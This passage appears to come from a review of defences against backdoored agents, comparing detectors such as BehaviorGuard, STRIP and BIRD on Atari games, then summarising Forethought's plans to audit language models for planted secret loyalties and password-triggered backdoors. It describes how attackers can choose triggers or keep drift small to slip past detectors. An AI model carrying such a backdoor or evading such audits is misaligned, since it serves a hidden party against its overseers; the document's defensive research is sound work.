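Any defence that relies on recognising or removing a trigger depends on assumptions about what triggers look like. Attacks such as Q-Incept let the attacker choose almost any trigger, so an attacker who knows the defence can choose one that breaks those assumptions.

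Rathbun and colleagues apply the same argument to BIRD, a 2023 defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the agent to stop responding to it. But their main experiments tested only state sanitisation, so their evidence against BIRD is less direct.

### Watching what the agent does

*BehaviorGuard* ignores the trigger and watches the agent's action probabilities. The owner first runs the agent without the trigger and records the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $d_k$ of the probability it gives to each action $k$. During use, the program measures at every step how far the current probability $p_k$ of each action is from its usual value, and combines the results for all $K$ actions into a drift score $D$:

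$$z_k = \frac{p_k - m_k}{d_k + \epsilon}, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A robot that normally goes left 20% of the time and suddenly does so with near certainty would get a high score.

A step counts as abnormal if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from the clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, the program starts replacing the agent's action half the time. The replacement is the action the agent most often took at that point in clean episodes.

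Waiting for five steps reduces false alarms, but it could miss BadRL, which uses rare, well-timed triggers. If the triggered steps are isolated, there would never be five abnormal ones in a row. The published tests don't include BadRL.

In the Atari tests, the detection score (AUC) was above 0.90 in every game, so a randomly chosen triggered run would rank as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean run more than 90% of the time. In three two-player games, a version of the detector that also measured sudden change caught 88 to 92% of triggered runs while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones.

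The next table compares Breakout results from the two 2026 papers. SHINE, like BIRD, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent. STRIP, originally designed for image classifiers, mixes each input with others and treats it as suspicious if the output hardly changes. The scores in the last two columns are lower because Chen and colleagues stopped each game after 550 steps.

| Defence | *BehaviorGuard* tests: no trigger | *BehaviorGuard* tests: trigger | *Plan2Cleanse* tests: no trigger | *Plan2Cleanse* tests: trigger |
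|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 | – | – |
| State sanitisation | 212 | 221 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | – | – |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | – | – |
| Plan2Cleanse | – | – | 22.9 | 20.5 |

STRIP's result shows that a method from image classification can work on agents, at least against a simple patch. State sanitisation halved the normal score in one set of tests and barely affected it in the other. Longer games may give the filter's errors more time to cause a mistake. In the *Plan2Cleanse* tests, the figures for sanitisation and BIRD are the same with and without the trigger, to the last published digit, which suggests the experimenters measured them only once.

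SHINE did best in the *BehaviorGuard* tests, but Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results, even after writing to its first author.

BehaviorGuard's protected agent scored a surprisingly high 518 with the trigger, more than the 445 it scored normally with no defence. The replacement action depends on how long the game has lasted, not on where the ball is, so it isn't clear why this would improve play. *BehaviorGuard* attributes scores above normal to "regularization effects", but the method doesn't retrain the agent.

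The paper also tested an attack with bounded rewards, citing the work that introduced Q-Incept. BehaviorGuard recovered 109% of the lost performance, compared with 72% for SHINE and 64% for BIRD. This is the closest either 2026 defence came to being tested on Q-Incept. However, the paper mentions only the bounded rewards, not the altered actions that make Q-Incept effective, so it may not have tested the full attack. Neither defence was tested on Daze.

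BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes to calibrate and run 1,000 episodes, 21 minutes longer than running them unprotected. BIRD took 1.3 hours in total, state sanitisation 2.2 and SHINE 6.8. BehaviorGuard's main practical weakness is that the clean runs must resemble the conditions in which the agent will work, so a new opponent or an updated policy may require new runs. An attacker could also train the backdoor to keep the drift small, which *BehaviorGuard* leaves to future work.

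### Records and audits at AI companies

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a more serious case, in which someone poisons an advanced language model so that it secretly serves them. Some versions are backdoors, in which a password activates the hidden loyalty or removes the model's safety limits.

The note, which Forethought describes as rough, sets out three levels of protection. At the strongest, called Plan A, a company would do the following:

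- record all training data in a way that nobody can secretly change, and filter out poisoned data
- audit the trained model, both by testing its behaviour and by examining its internal workings
- prevent anyone from replacing the audited model with another one.

Plan B drops the record of training data, and Plan C keeps only the audits. In January 2026, the note's author suspected that leading AI companies were at Plan C. The author thought behavioural audits could probably detect a secret loyalty in models at the time, but that this might change as models became better at hiding things.

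Forethought proposes testing these protections with two teams, one planting backdoors and the other looking for them. The attackers would gradually get more options, such as practising against the defenders' filters or inspecting the model midway through training. If practising helps the attackers too much, companies might need to keep the details of their filters secret. The evasive trigger that defeated state sanitisation is an example of the same problem in games.

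The defenders could also plant several passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, hoping it would then ignore the attacker's password too. The note presents this as an open question, not a tested method.

All of these proposals concern training data in general, and the note doesn't discuss rewards separately. The tamper-proof record is the most relevant to rewards, but only if it includes every reward along with the prompt, the response and the exact version of the grader. A company could then rerun the grader and compare the scores. If the attacker had corrupted the grader, rerunning it would reproduce the false scores, so the company would need a second, independent grader.

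Filtering could catch mislabelled preferences, or the altered prompts that plant a backdoor even when the checker gives correct rewards. It is less likely to catch a false reward attached to an ordinary-looking response, because nothing in the text is wrong. An audit of the finished model doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, but the auditor has to bring out the hidden behaviour without knowing the password.
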